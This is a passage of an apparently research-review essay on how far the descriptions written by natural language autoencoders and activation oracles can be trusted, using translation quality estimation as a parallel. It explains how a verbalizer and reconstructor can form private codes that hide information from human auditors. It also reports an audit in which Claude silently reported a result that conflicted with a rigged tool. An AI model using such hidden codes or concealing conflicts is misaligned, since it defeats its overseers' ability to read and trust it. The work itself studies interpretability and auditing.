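These audits all concern claims about the text, but Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, tested a claim about the model's processing. Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model questions with and without some influence, such as a user who first states an opinion, and counted a model as swayed if its answer changed to the one the influence favoured. For each model, Sood took 200 descriptions and rebuilt the activation from four versions of each: the original, one with an added sentence correctly stating whether the opinion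 had swayed the model, one with a sentence stating the opposite, and one with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Reconstructions with the true sentence were no better than those with the false one, and both were worse than those with the unrelated sentence.

Back-translation may turn both "Ravi's proposal" and "Mohan's proposal" into "his proposal", so it can't show which one the translator wrote. Similarly, the reconstruction score couldn't show which of Sood's two sentences was true.

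The activation sometimes contained the information that the description left out. In another of Sood's tests, the influence was a statement about which option most people had chosen. A probe on Qwen's activations scored 0.86 at separating swayed answers from unswayed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given the descriptions scored 0.58, no better than one given only the model's answer.

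Sood proposes that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting whether an influence had worked. The experiment supports this for the two existing reconstructors, but it doesn't show that every NLA would have the same problem. Sentences reporting whether an influence worked may have been rare in these reconstructors' training data, and a reconstructor trained on them might learn to use them. Sood also added the sentences to descriptions from the stated-opinion test. The wording of those descriptions already predicted quite well whether the model had been swayed, so an extra sentence could add less.

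Bazzani and Mossing offer a similar explanation for the two tests on which scores fell while reconstruction kept improving. In their other tests, scores for detecting a misleading hint and guessing a blogger's age hardly changed after the first 100 iterations, perhaps because the activations held little more information to find. Scores for finding a secret word kept rising for most of training, so the verbalizer was probably still learning. FVE rose throughout, so it could not be used to tell these cases apart. The quality score of Oksanen's trained back-translator was misleading in the same way, since it rose while the back-translator hid more errors. Tests that resemble the intended task would be a better guide to when to stop training an NLA.

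### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is true. They distinguish between *identifying* a state, or saying enough to pick it out, and *characterising* it, or saying what it does. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the right activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

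They interpret the deletion test accordingly. If the score measured truth, they argue, a false claim should affect it equally whether or not the claim was related to the passage. Related false claims do better than unrelated ones because they bring the reconstruction closer to the right activation, and true claims do best because they usually bring it closest. Every claim in that test was about the text, so the test provided no evidence about claims that explain what the model was doing.

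The distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it is not entirely sharp. A model that is about to soften bad news probably has a different activation from one that is only reading an apology, and if so, saying which is the case does both. Šekrst and Geld accept that explanatory words can affect the reconstruction, but reply that the score depends on this effect and not on whether the explanation is true, which seems right. Whether a particular explanatory claim affects the score needs to be tested case by case, as Sood did, and even a claim that does affect it may be wrong about what the state does. Denamganaï also points out that training never requires the verbalizer to rule out a competing account of the same activation.

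The best reply is that descriptions contain real and useful information even when their wording is unreliable. The descriptions that identified an English-speaking user as Russian led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data. They later found that some prompts had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. They also gave NLAs to AI agents auditing a Haiku 3.5 model that had a hidden motive. Some of these agents worked out the motive without seeing the model's training data. Agents with earlier tools had not reliably done this.

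Bazzani and Mossing provide more systematic evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of an essay's author. They phrased each question in 32 ways and gave the model either the text or NLA descriptions of a few of its activations from reading that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had but could not report when asked directly.

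These results show that the descriptions are more than plausible prose, and they are a good reason to use NLAs to find leads. They don't make individual claims trustworthy, because the researchers confirmed each result with evidence other than reconstruction, such as the faulty training data or the known dates of the texts. Šekrst and Geld point out that an auditor looking for deception or a hidden goal usually has no such evidence, so the NLA's claim may remain an untested hypothesis.

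## Can the describing model and the reconstructing model share a private code?

Some false details help the reconstruction in a way any reader could follow. "Tracy Ellzell" was the wrong name, but a reader can still infer from it that the passage mentions a person. A *private code*, by contrast, is wording that carries information between two models trained together but means something else to an outsider. If a verbalizer wrote "mirror" whenever a story took place in a forest, and its reconstructor had learned the connection, the reconstructor could still recover the activation. But a reader would think the story contained a mirror and wouldn't know it was set in a forest.

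Two models can develop a private code without any planning. Suppose that, by chance, the verbalizer mentions a mirror in 8% of its descriptions of forest stories and 4% of its other descriptions. The reconstructor learns to return the average activation that accompanies each text, so when a description mentions a mirror, it returns an activation slightly closer to those of forest stories. Mentioning a mirror then slightly increases the reward for forest stories, so the verbalizer learns to do it more often for them, which strengthens the association.

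### An earlier case with images

CycleGAN, a 2017 system, learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without needing matching pairs. One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turns a map into a photograph. Training rewards *F* for maps that look real, and rewards both networks when *G*(*F*(*x*)), the photograph reconstructed from that map, is close to *x*.

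Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of each roof, so an ordinary map isn't enough to rebuild the photograph. They found that *F* had learned to add information about the photograph to the map as a nearly imperceptible pattern of fine detail, which *G* could use to rebuild it. They compare the pattern to an adversarial example, an input with tiny alterations that people overlook but change a network's output.

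Training an NLA creates similar pressures. The reconstruction reward corresponds to the photograph's round trip, while the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it, which keep the text fluent, correspond to the reward for realistic maps.

Text can hide less information than an image can, because a reader can see every word, but it can still hide some. Suppose a 500-token description has 50 places where either of two wordings would work equally well. Those choices could carry 50 bits, enough to distinguish 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) activations, without changing what the text means to a reader.

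### Swapping "dog" and "cat"

A code can also change what the text means. Suppose a trained NLA is modified so that the words "dog" and "cat" are swapped in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing the vector. For the greyhound passage, the verbalizer now writes "a cat race". The reconstructor changes this back to "a dog race" and returns the same vector as before, with the same error of about 0.04. This holds for every activation, so FVE doesn't change either. But a human reading the description would wrongly think the passage is about a cat race.

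Denamganaï proves a general version of this. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and σ a *relabelling*, which is any rule that replaces each text with another and can be exactly reversed. The new verbalizer writes σ(*V*(*h*)) for an activation *h*, and the new reconstructor applies the reverse rule, σ⁻¹, before *R*. The round trip gives

*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)),

which is what the original pair gave. Denamganaï's first proposition is that every reconstruction score is therefore the same for a pair of models and for all its relabellings. The proof assumes that the score depends only on which activations go in and which reconstructions come out. It doesn't cover scores computed on edited descriptions, such as those in Dingeto's flip test, because the verbalizer didn't write those texts.

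The second proposition concerns a reader who uses the descriptions to tell true accounts of an activation from false ones. This reader scores the same on the relabelled descriptions as a reader who misreads every text *z* as σ(*z*) would on the originals. For example, an ordinary reader of "a cat race" does exactly as badly as someone who reads "a dog race" but thinks "dog" means cat. So a reader's score stays the same under every relabelling only if it doesn't depend on how the reader interprets the words. A reader who only has to decide whether a passage is about animals or money would score the same if "dog" and "cat" were swapped, but not if animal words were swapped with money words. If the relabelling is drawn at random, the expected score is that of a reader given an unrelated text.

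Together, the two propositions imply that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader who takes the text at face value will learn anything true. A reader who knew the relabelling could undo it, but a person auditing a network does not know it.

W. V. Quine raised a philosophical form of this problem in 1960. He argued that linguists could write two manuals for translating the same language that both fit everything its speakers say and do, yet give incompatible translations of their sentences. He concluded that there was no fact about which manual was right. Here, however, the explanations are in English, so they can be judged by what their words ordinarily mean. "A cat race" is a false description of a greyhound race even if the reconstructing model can recover the original representation from it.

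The propositions show that reconstruction permits a private code, not that training produces one. Denamganaï notes that high reconstruction scores could still accompany readable descriptions among the NLAs that people train. The penalty for drifting from the warm-started verbalizer also discourages arbitrary swaps. Suppose that verbalizer would have written "cat" for the greyhound passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Always writing it adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.069 at the weight of 0.01 that Bazzani and Mossing used. A pure swap doesn't improve reconstruction, so it would lower the total reward. But the reconstruction reward is the negative logarithm of the error, so a false word that reduced the error by more than about 7% would still increase the total reward.

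### Rewording the description

If some of the information is in a description's exact wording, rewriting the description without changing its meaning should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on their Claude NLAs. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and these drops did not grow during training. They concluded there was little evidence of hidden information.

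Two of their other rewrites, one that made the description coherent and one that summarised it in two or three sentences, harmed reconstruction much more. The harm may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. That is a fair reason to discount the summaries, but the coherent rewrites are harder to dismiss because they removed claims that contradicted each other. A reader can't believe two contradictory claims at once, but together they may have helped the reconstructor. Deleting the same amount of consistent text would show whether the contradictions were especially useful.

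Dingeto made similar changes to descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA:

| Change to the description | Share of the reconstruction score left |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle all the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

Paraphrases and synonyms should have badly disrupted a code based on exact word choice. The large loss from shuffling is weaker evidence of a code than it may seem, because word order matters in ordinary English too. "The dog behind the horse" and "the horse behind the dog" use the same words but describe different scenes, and a reader would also lose the meaning of a shuffled description.

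Denamganaï expected to find a private code in the same NLA but mostly didn't. A model not involved in the NLA's training paraphrased descriptions from 60 conversations. Denamganaï then measured how far the reconstruction's direction moved, on a scale where 0 is no movement and 1 is the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's description. The median paraphrase scored 0.021, and shuffling the words scored 0.152. Reconstructions could be matched to the right activation among 40 candidates about 92% of the time, both before and after paraphrasing.

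There were two signs of a small code. First, Denamganaï compared the outside paraphrases with versions in which the verbalizer's own next-best words replaced some of the originals. With the same amount of wording changed, the outside paraphrases did more damage, by 0.073 (*p* = 0.041). Second, about 5% of the paraphrases scored above 0.25 although a judge had accepted them as keeping the meaning, and nothing in the text showed which ones these were. The outside model and the verbalizer also both came from Qwen2.5-7B, so shared wording habits could have survived the rewrite.

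A larger limitation of rewording is that it preserves codes based on meaning. "A cat race" might become "a contest between felines", or "une course de chats" in French. A reconstructor that had learned to treat all mentions of cats as mentions of dogs would recover the right activation from any of them. Likewise, if Zhang and Turner's false NLA relied on its Portuguese fishing villages, it might do equally well with "coastal settlements in Portugal". A small loss after rewording is therefore evidence against information hidden in word choice or order, but provides little evidence about falsehoods that follow a consistent pattern.

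### Codes in synthetic stories

Replacing the reconstructor with one that never trained with the verbalizer can expose a private code, because the new reconstructor should still work with ordinary English but fail with the code. To know which claims were true, Dingeto built target models that processed only simple stories made from a template. These models were small transformers trained from scratch on 120,000 stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, drawn from lists of 8 to 20 words. Dingeto took each activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the rest of the story, so it could not contain the activity or ending.

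The verbalizer and reconstructor started from correct descriptions of whole stories and then trained for reconstruction. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put Mia at a market with a mirror, and added that Mia went on to paint and found a shell. Its reconstruction score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Dingeto then ran the flip test on each word, using another word from the same list:

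| Word in the description | True? | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" mattered most, although the activation had no information about what Mia would do next. The verbalizer had to name some activity, so its choice could encode other information. 8 activities and 8 endings give 64 combinations, so these two words alone could carry 6 bits.

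Codes of this kind appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three with these stories and two with a similar set about a marketplace. In the parts of the description that carried codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. Starting from correct descriptions evidently did not prevent codes, though those descriptions also trained the verbalizer to state activities and endings that it could not infer from its input.

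Dingeto then scored the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor. The share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The share of true claims held up, whereas it should have fallen too if the new reconstructor were simply worse. Another independent reconstructor, trained on sentences with different phrasing and word order, gave nearly the same results. The codes were therefore specific to the pair that had trained together.

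Private codes are easy to find in the stories, and perhaps easy to form, because the vocabulary is tiny and the verbalizer must fill every blank even when it lacks the information to do so. Real verbalizers write free text, although their warm start may similarly push them to fill in missing information.

This test can also mislead. An independent reconstructor that learned from the same summaries as the verbalizer can share a convention with it, even if the two never trained together. For example, any reconstructor trained on Claude's false summaries could learn the patterns in them. The score can also fall only because the new reconstructor is unfamiliar with the verbalizer's style. Checking that the new reconstructor can still use true claims rules this out, but requires knowing which claims are true.

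### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. While the target model trains, simple linear classifiers read its activations and try to predict chosen facts, such as the place and object in a story. The target model and the classifiers together minimise

language-modelling loss + *w* × classifier loss,

where *w* sets how much the classifiers matter. The facts come from the text itself, so no description is involved in which a code could form. Dingeto also tried training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This made things worse, because a reconstruction keeps only part of an activation, and the training erased some of the rest.

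In the synthetic setting, RECAP worked almost perfectly. Newly trained probes could read every chosen fact, and newly trained NLAs stated those facts correctly nearly every time. None of the five runs developed codes. For the story about Mia, the description now gave the right name, place and object, and the reconstruction depended on all three. The language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats, so the geometric mean probability given to the correct next token fell by about 0.1%.

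Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model that Dingeto trained further on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared recently. RECAP raised a fresh probe's score from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token roughly 1% less probability. Dingeto could not distinguish this increase from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, or 13–18% less probability.

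The descriptions improved less than the probe did. The share of stated words that had appeared rose from 6% to 44%, but the reconstruction depended on 78% of the stated words, so it still relied on many false ones. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap between the probe and the text. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the description. On the RECAP model, a probe scored 0.965 at ranking true claims above false ones, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary model.

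Dingeto also replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. These avoided about 87% of the loss that a random false word would have caused. The RECAP probe still scored 0.95 at distinguishing them from true words, while the ordinary model's probe performed at chance.

RECAP requires access to the target model's training, so it cannot help someone auditing a finished model. Its effect also fades if training continues without the classifiers. After 250 such steps, a probe's accuracy at identifying which of the 64 words had appeared at a given position fell from 99% to 32%, though using the classifiers on every tenth step kept it at 89%. RECAP did not help with words outside the chosen list. Even for chosen content, it shows only what an activation stores, not whether the model uses it. In Dingeto's tests, altering the stored content barely changed the model's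 behaviour.

The classifiers also need correct answers to learn from. These are easy to get for words in a text, but nobody can supply them for a model's intentions, which are often what an auditor most wants to know.

### Codes in released NLAs

The evidence from released NLAs is more mixed than the synthetic results. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B and used each to read descriptions. The reconstructor turned a description and several possible accounts of a conversation into vectors, then favoured the account whose vector was closest to the description's. If a verbalizer and its own reconstructor shared a private code, that reconstructor should have picked out the true account more reliably than the other NLA's reconstructor did.

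Qwen's descriptions showed no sign of a private code. The two reconstructors' scores on them differed by 0.3 percentage points of the distance between the shuffled baseline and a perfect score, well within the margin of error. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor scored 12 points higher than Qwen's, which suggests a shared code. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account, Gemma's reconstructor scored 18 points lower than Qwen's, and this reversal remains unexplained. Neither reconstructor was good at distinguishing true accounts from close false ones, so private codes can't be the main reason for that failure.

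Denamganaï also cites a study by Audrey Anurin, who found that one model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, with a loss equivalent to roughly 20–60% of the gain from joint training. Gemma 3 27B's NLA rose from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71, so a proportional loss would lower it to between 0.51 and 0.64. Some of this loss may come from private conventions and some from differences between the models. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the prompt, which any competent reconstructor could use.

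Most false claims in released NLAs seem to have a simpler cause than a private code. Dingeto concludes that the specific facts missing from the Qwen descriptions are largely missing from the activations too, whereas in the synthetic stories the activation held facts that the verbalizer put into code. A wrong guess at a missing name can still give any reader a hint about the topic. Replacing the reconstructor would help distinguish such hints from a private code, since a false name that also helps an independent reconstructor is probably a hint.

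Average results like these are only limited evidence that a single description is reliable, because about one in twenty of Denamganaï's paraphrases seriously damaged the reconstruction for no visible reason. Anyone with the reconstructor can check a description by paraphrasing it several times and comparing the reconstructions. If the reconstructions differ widely, some of the information was in wording that the reader had no reason to think important.

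## Can a translation or a description be scored without a correct answer to compare it with?

A translation can be scored using only the source and the translation itself, which is called *quality estimation*. The scores are quite accurate for whole translation systems but much less accurate for single passages. Quality estimation is useful because people who need a translation, such as a company translating its manual into 20 languages, don't already have a correct one to compare it with. Researchers who study activations never have a correct description, so they need some form of quality estimation too.

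Methods for scoring translations have been tested far more than methods for scoring descriptions. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares automatic scores with the judgements of people who read both languages. These comparisons have revealed several failures in the automatic scores that could also affect scores for descriptions.

### From marked errors to automatic scores

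In a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each wrong stretch of a translation, names the kind of error and grades it as minor or major. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, a minor error generally costs 1 point and a major one 5. Their example of a bad translation is "I don't speak Spanish!" for the Italian "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian." An annotator might mark it like this:

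| Marked text | Kind of error | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | Accuracy (should be "We") | Major | −5 |
| "Spanish" | Accuracy (should be "Italian") | Major | −5 |
| "!" | Punctuation | Minor | −1 |

The total is −11. "We not speak Italian" reads worse but might lose only 1 point, for its grammar.

For most languages, WMT now uses a simpler scheme in which annotators mark errors as minor or major, then rate the whole translation from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 evaluation, 49% of them major. Because annotators do not record the kind of error, these data cannot directly show whether a translation lost points for fluency or adequacy.

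A trained scorer is a network that learns to predict human ratings. COMETKiwi, a well-known scorer from 2022, takes the source and the translation and produces one number. Training on translations from earlier evaluations brings that number closer to the ratings people gave. This training doesn't indicate why a translation got its rating, so the network can learn to rely on anything that predicts ratings, including features of the text unrelated to meaning.

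A large language model can also score a translation without any training on ratings, if it is given the source, the translation and scoring instructions. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues used a single prompt to get a score, a list of MQM errors and a corrected translation from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They found that the scores ranked translation systems about as people did, and matched people's rankings better than older trained scorers did. A list of errors also gives a bilingual reader something to check, which a score alone does not.

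### How accurate the scores are

WMT measures accuracy in two ways. For whole systems, it compares each pair of systems and checks whether the scorer and the human annotators favour the same one with similar statistical confidence. For single passages, it takes pairs of translations of the same passage and counts how often the scorer and the annotators agree on which is better or on a tie. Both measures run from 0 to 1. These are some of the 2025 results, averaged over 14 language pairs:

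| Scorer | What it reads | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | Human reference and translation | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Sentinel-src gives every translation of the same passage the same score, so its results show how well a scorer can do without using the translation. The measure chrF only counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, yet it beat every language model on single passages. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and do not fully explain it. They had chosen difficult texts and longer passages than in earlier years.

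By 2026, language models had overtaken chrF on single passages too. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints WMT's results for eight translation directions. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, working without references, scored 0.924 on whole systems and 0.736 on single passages. chrF scored 0.890 and 0.601, and COMETKiwi scored 0.724 and 0.426. The measure for single passages became a correlation that year, so 0.736 can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures.

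As with round trips, judging single passages is harder than ranking systems. Scores can also be hard to compare across languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine scoring methods and found that they gave equally good translations different scores depending on the language. A system's average score over several languages could therefore disagree with human judgement.

### Scoring without reading the source

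In 2020, Shuo Sun, Francisco Guzmán and Lucia Specia warned that quality-estimation models could do well on the standard tests while reading only the source or only the translation. To detect this problem, WMT now includes scorers that are given only part of the input, such as the two Sentinel models above. In 2025, Sentinel-cand, which never reads the source, beat COMETKiwi on both measures and was slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 on single passages.

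A scorer that judges only fluency can get many comparisons right, because fluency and adequacy usually favour the same system, as Shayegh and colleagues found. But it fails on fluent translations with the wrong meaning, which are the most likely to deceive a reader. Lavie and colleagues report that scorers were still susceptible to fluent text unrelated to the source in tests designed to expose weaknesses. Fluent mistranslations are also common. *Hy-MT3* reports that Tencent's own judge found at least one accuracy error in 56% of 5,000 translations by the company's previous model.

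Descriptions of activations carry the same risk. A judge might prefer detailed, confident descriptions, and better verbalizers might write more of them. Better verbalizers would then score higher even if the scores didn't measure whether any description matched its activation. The shuffled baseline used for labels helps to detect this, because a description of the wrong activation is just as fluent as a description of the right one.

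### Errors that scorers miss

Small changes in wording can reverse an instruction without making the sentence less fluent. Oksanen describes a 2021 WMT task on finding critical errors, such as a removed negation or a wrong number. For English to German, the best system's answers correlated at only 0.55 with the correct ones. In a separate test, a strong quality-estimation model missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites.

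Oksanen also trained a checker, using the same small model and farm-machinery manuals as for the back-translator that hid errors. The checker learned to read the English and the translation together and report differences. It caught most of the planted errors but was weak on changed units, such as 85 Nm becoming 85 N, and on kinds of number changes that were absent from its training data. A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught those errors but also flagged harmless rewording. On real Finnish translations, most of the checker's alerts were false alarms caused by ordinary differences between the two languages, so it could waste much of a reviewer's time.

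Scorers can miss much larger failures too. In 2025, some systems translated English into Serbian using Latin letters instead of the Cyrillic that WMT had asked for. Lavie and colleagues tested how well scorers could identify translations that annotators had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human annotator achieved an F1 score of 0.86, and GPT-4.1 achieved 0.74. A scorer based on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model achieved 0.23 when working without references, although its accuracy at ranking whole systems was 0.833. An auditor who trusted it because of its ranking accuracy would have missed most of these very bad translations or raised many false alarms. The F1 scores are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each scorer's cut-off after seeing the human ratings.

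### Scores used as training targets

A score can become less reliable once developers train systems to raise it. Lavie and colleagues suspected that this had happened with some of the translation systems in the 2025 evaluation, so they repeated the analysis using only systems that were unlikely to have been trained this way. The accuracy of COMET-22, a popular training target, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and chrF, which are less likely to have been training targets, hardly changed.

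Sentinel-cand had the largest rise, from 0.572 to 0.684. Few developers probably trained their systems against it directly, but it was trained on the same sort of ratings as COMET. A plausible explanation is that the optimised systems had learned to write text that gets high scores from any scorer of this type. COMETKiwi rose only to 0.551, so optimised systems do not explain why it did worse than a scorer that ignores the source.

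Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any score used in its training. For an NLA, this rules out the reconstruction score.

### Checking a translation with questions

A single number does not tell a reader which part of a translation is wrong. *AskQE* (2025) instead uses a set of questions about the source. A model answers each one twice, first from the source and then from a back-translation of the output. The score is the average similarity of the two answers:

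score = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ) / *n*,

where *D*ᵢ is the similarity of the two answers to question *i*, and *n* is the number of questions.

Suppose a manual says "Grease the bearing after 30 hours" and the translation says 300. Both texts answer "What needs greasing?" with "the bearing", so the similarity is 1. They answer "After how many hours?" with "30" and "300", so an exact comparison gives 0. The average score is 0.5. With eight more questions about details that were translated correctly, it would be 0.9, which looks reassuring even though the bearing might fail. Listing the questions whose answers differ, which *AskQE* also suggests, would be more useful to the reader than the average.

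The method can only find errors that some question asks about, and it shares the weaknesses of back-translation and of automatic comparisons of meaning.

Researchers can test a description in a similar way if they have questions with known answers, as Chalnev did with yes-or-no questions about news items. Without known answers, they have nothing to compare an answer based on the description with, but they can still measure how confident the model that produced the answer is.

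### Confidence in an oracle's answers

Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, often guess without any sign that they are guessing. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether a useful measure of confidence could be extracted from four oracles. The target models were from the Qwen and Gemma families and had 8 to 27 billion parameters.

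Their test was the secret-word game that Karvonen and colleagues had used. It involved twenty copies of each target model, each trained to hint at a different word. A copy received a prompt such as "Hint me", and the oracle had to name the word from the copy's activations at the last ten tokens. With 20 words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, each method had 6,000 trials. An oracle without the activations could be right at most one time in twenty.

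They compared five ways of measuring confidence:

- *Answer probability* is the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- *Agreement* is the share of 20 randomly sampled answers that name the most common word.
- *Stated number* is the oracle's written reply when asked for its confidence from 0 to 100.
- *Confidence labels* use the probabilities the oracle gives to five fixed replies, from "very low" to "very high", whichever it would have written.
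- *Forced choice* compares the probabilities the oracle gives to the 20 possible words.

Torrielli and colleagues judged each method by its calibration and its AUROC. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the share of answers that are right, and the calibration error is the average gap between the two. If an oracle is 80% confident in 100 answers and gets 50 right, the gap is 0.3. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An oracle that is right 22% of the time and always reports 22% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to trust.

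The table gives the range over the four oracles, with agreement measured at the standard sampling temperature of 1:

| Method | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

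The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. The label probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones, so they contained some information about confidence.

Forced choice worked best on every oracle and found many more of the words. In most wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 candidates and instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or left the answer blank. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.03 to "blue", 0.01 to "moon", 0.01 to the other 18 candidates together and most of the rest to "secret". In free text it will probably write "secret", but forced choice considers only the 20 candidates, so it picks "blue" with a confidence of 0.03/0.05, or 60%. When none of the 20 sampled answers contained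 the right word, forced choice still found it about a quarter of the time. A vague answer from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks the information.

But forced choice works only if the list contains the right word. If "blue" were missing from the list in the example, the method would choose "moon" with a confidence of 0.01/0.02, or 50%. The right word was always on the list in these experiments, so they do not show how often an incomplete list would produce confident errors.

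Torrielli and colleagues recommend that an auditor who has no list use agreement among sampled answers. With known answers for as few as five secret words, the auditor can choose a sampling temperature at which agreement matches accuracy. With more labelled data, a rescaled answer probability does about as well and needs one answer instead of 20. Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has neither a list nor labelled examples, but agreement can still help them decide which answers to investigate first.

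### Agreement between samples

Sampling many answers reduces the effect of chance in the oracle's choice of words, but all the answers come from one model reading one set of activations, so any mistake the model tends to make will appear in most of them. Suppose an activation from the greyhound passage records only that the dog has caught up with the field, and the oracle has learned that stories about overtaking usually end in victory. If asked who won, the oracle might answer "the greyhound" 18 times out of 20, giving 90% agreement even though nobody has won yet.

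The level of agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which the researcher chooses. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied. For Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 cut the calibration error of agreement from 0.48 to 0.10 on the same activations, while accuracy changed only from 23% to 21%. Agreement ranked answers almost equally well at both temperatures (AUROC 0.84 and 0.81), so it is safer to use it for ranking than to read it as a probability.

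Translation judges can score consistently and still be wrong. *Hy-MT3* reports that ten repeated scores from Tencent's judge for the same translation had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 15.6 points for ten human annotators. But the judge agreed with experts on which of two translations was better only 59.9% of the time, which was above the annotators' average of 54.7% but far from reliable. The two standard deviations are also not quite comparable, since one comes from repeated runs of the same models and the other from ten different people.

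Jan Bauer and colleagues keep only the oracle answers that recur in enough samples. This filter should remove many random inventions, but it cannot remove a false claim that the oracle makes every time. A reader might trust such a claim more because it passed the filter.

### Claims that recur across tokens

NLA users apply a similar test when they give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such claims are more often true. They described the last ten tokens of each text, split the final token's description into claims and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim. Recurring claims were more often true. Checking for recurrence also uses more evidence than sampling one activation repeatedly, because each token has its own activation.

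But part of the pattern may come from the kind of claim that recurs. A passage's theme usually stays the same for ten tokens, and claims about themes are true more often than claims about names or quotations. To show that recurrence adds information, researchers would need to compare claims of the same kind, such as recurring claims about names with non-recurring ones.

A claim about the network's processing can be true at only one token. In Bazzani and Mossing's version of the secret-word game, NLA descriptions included the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. Discarding claims made at only one token would have removed many correct answers. When a model made up a fact, however, descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention anywhere in the passage that contained it.

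One of Anthropic's audits shows how where a claim appears can matter more than how often it recurs. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They also used an independent method to trace the answer to a result the model had worked out before calling the tool, which confirmed where 491 came from but not their interpretation of the references to deception.

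Recurrence is a reasonable test for claims about stable content, such as a passage's subject, but it can reject true claims about brief events in the network.

### Rewarding accurate claims

The accuracy reward that Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer is an alternative to filtering out false claims afterwards. For a description that Claude scored *s* out of 9, they added

0.0213 × (*s* − 5)/4

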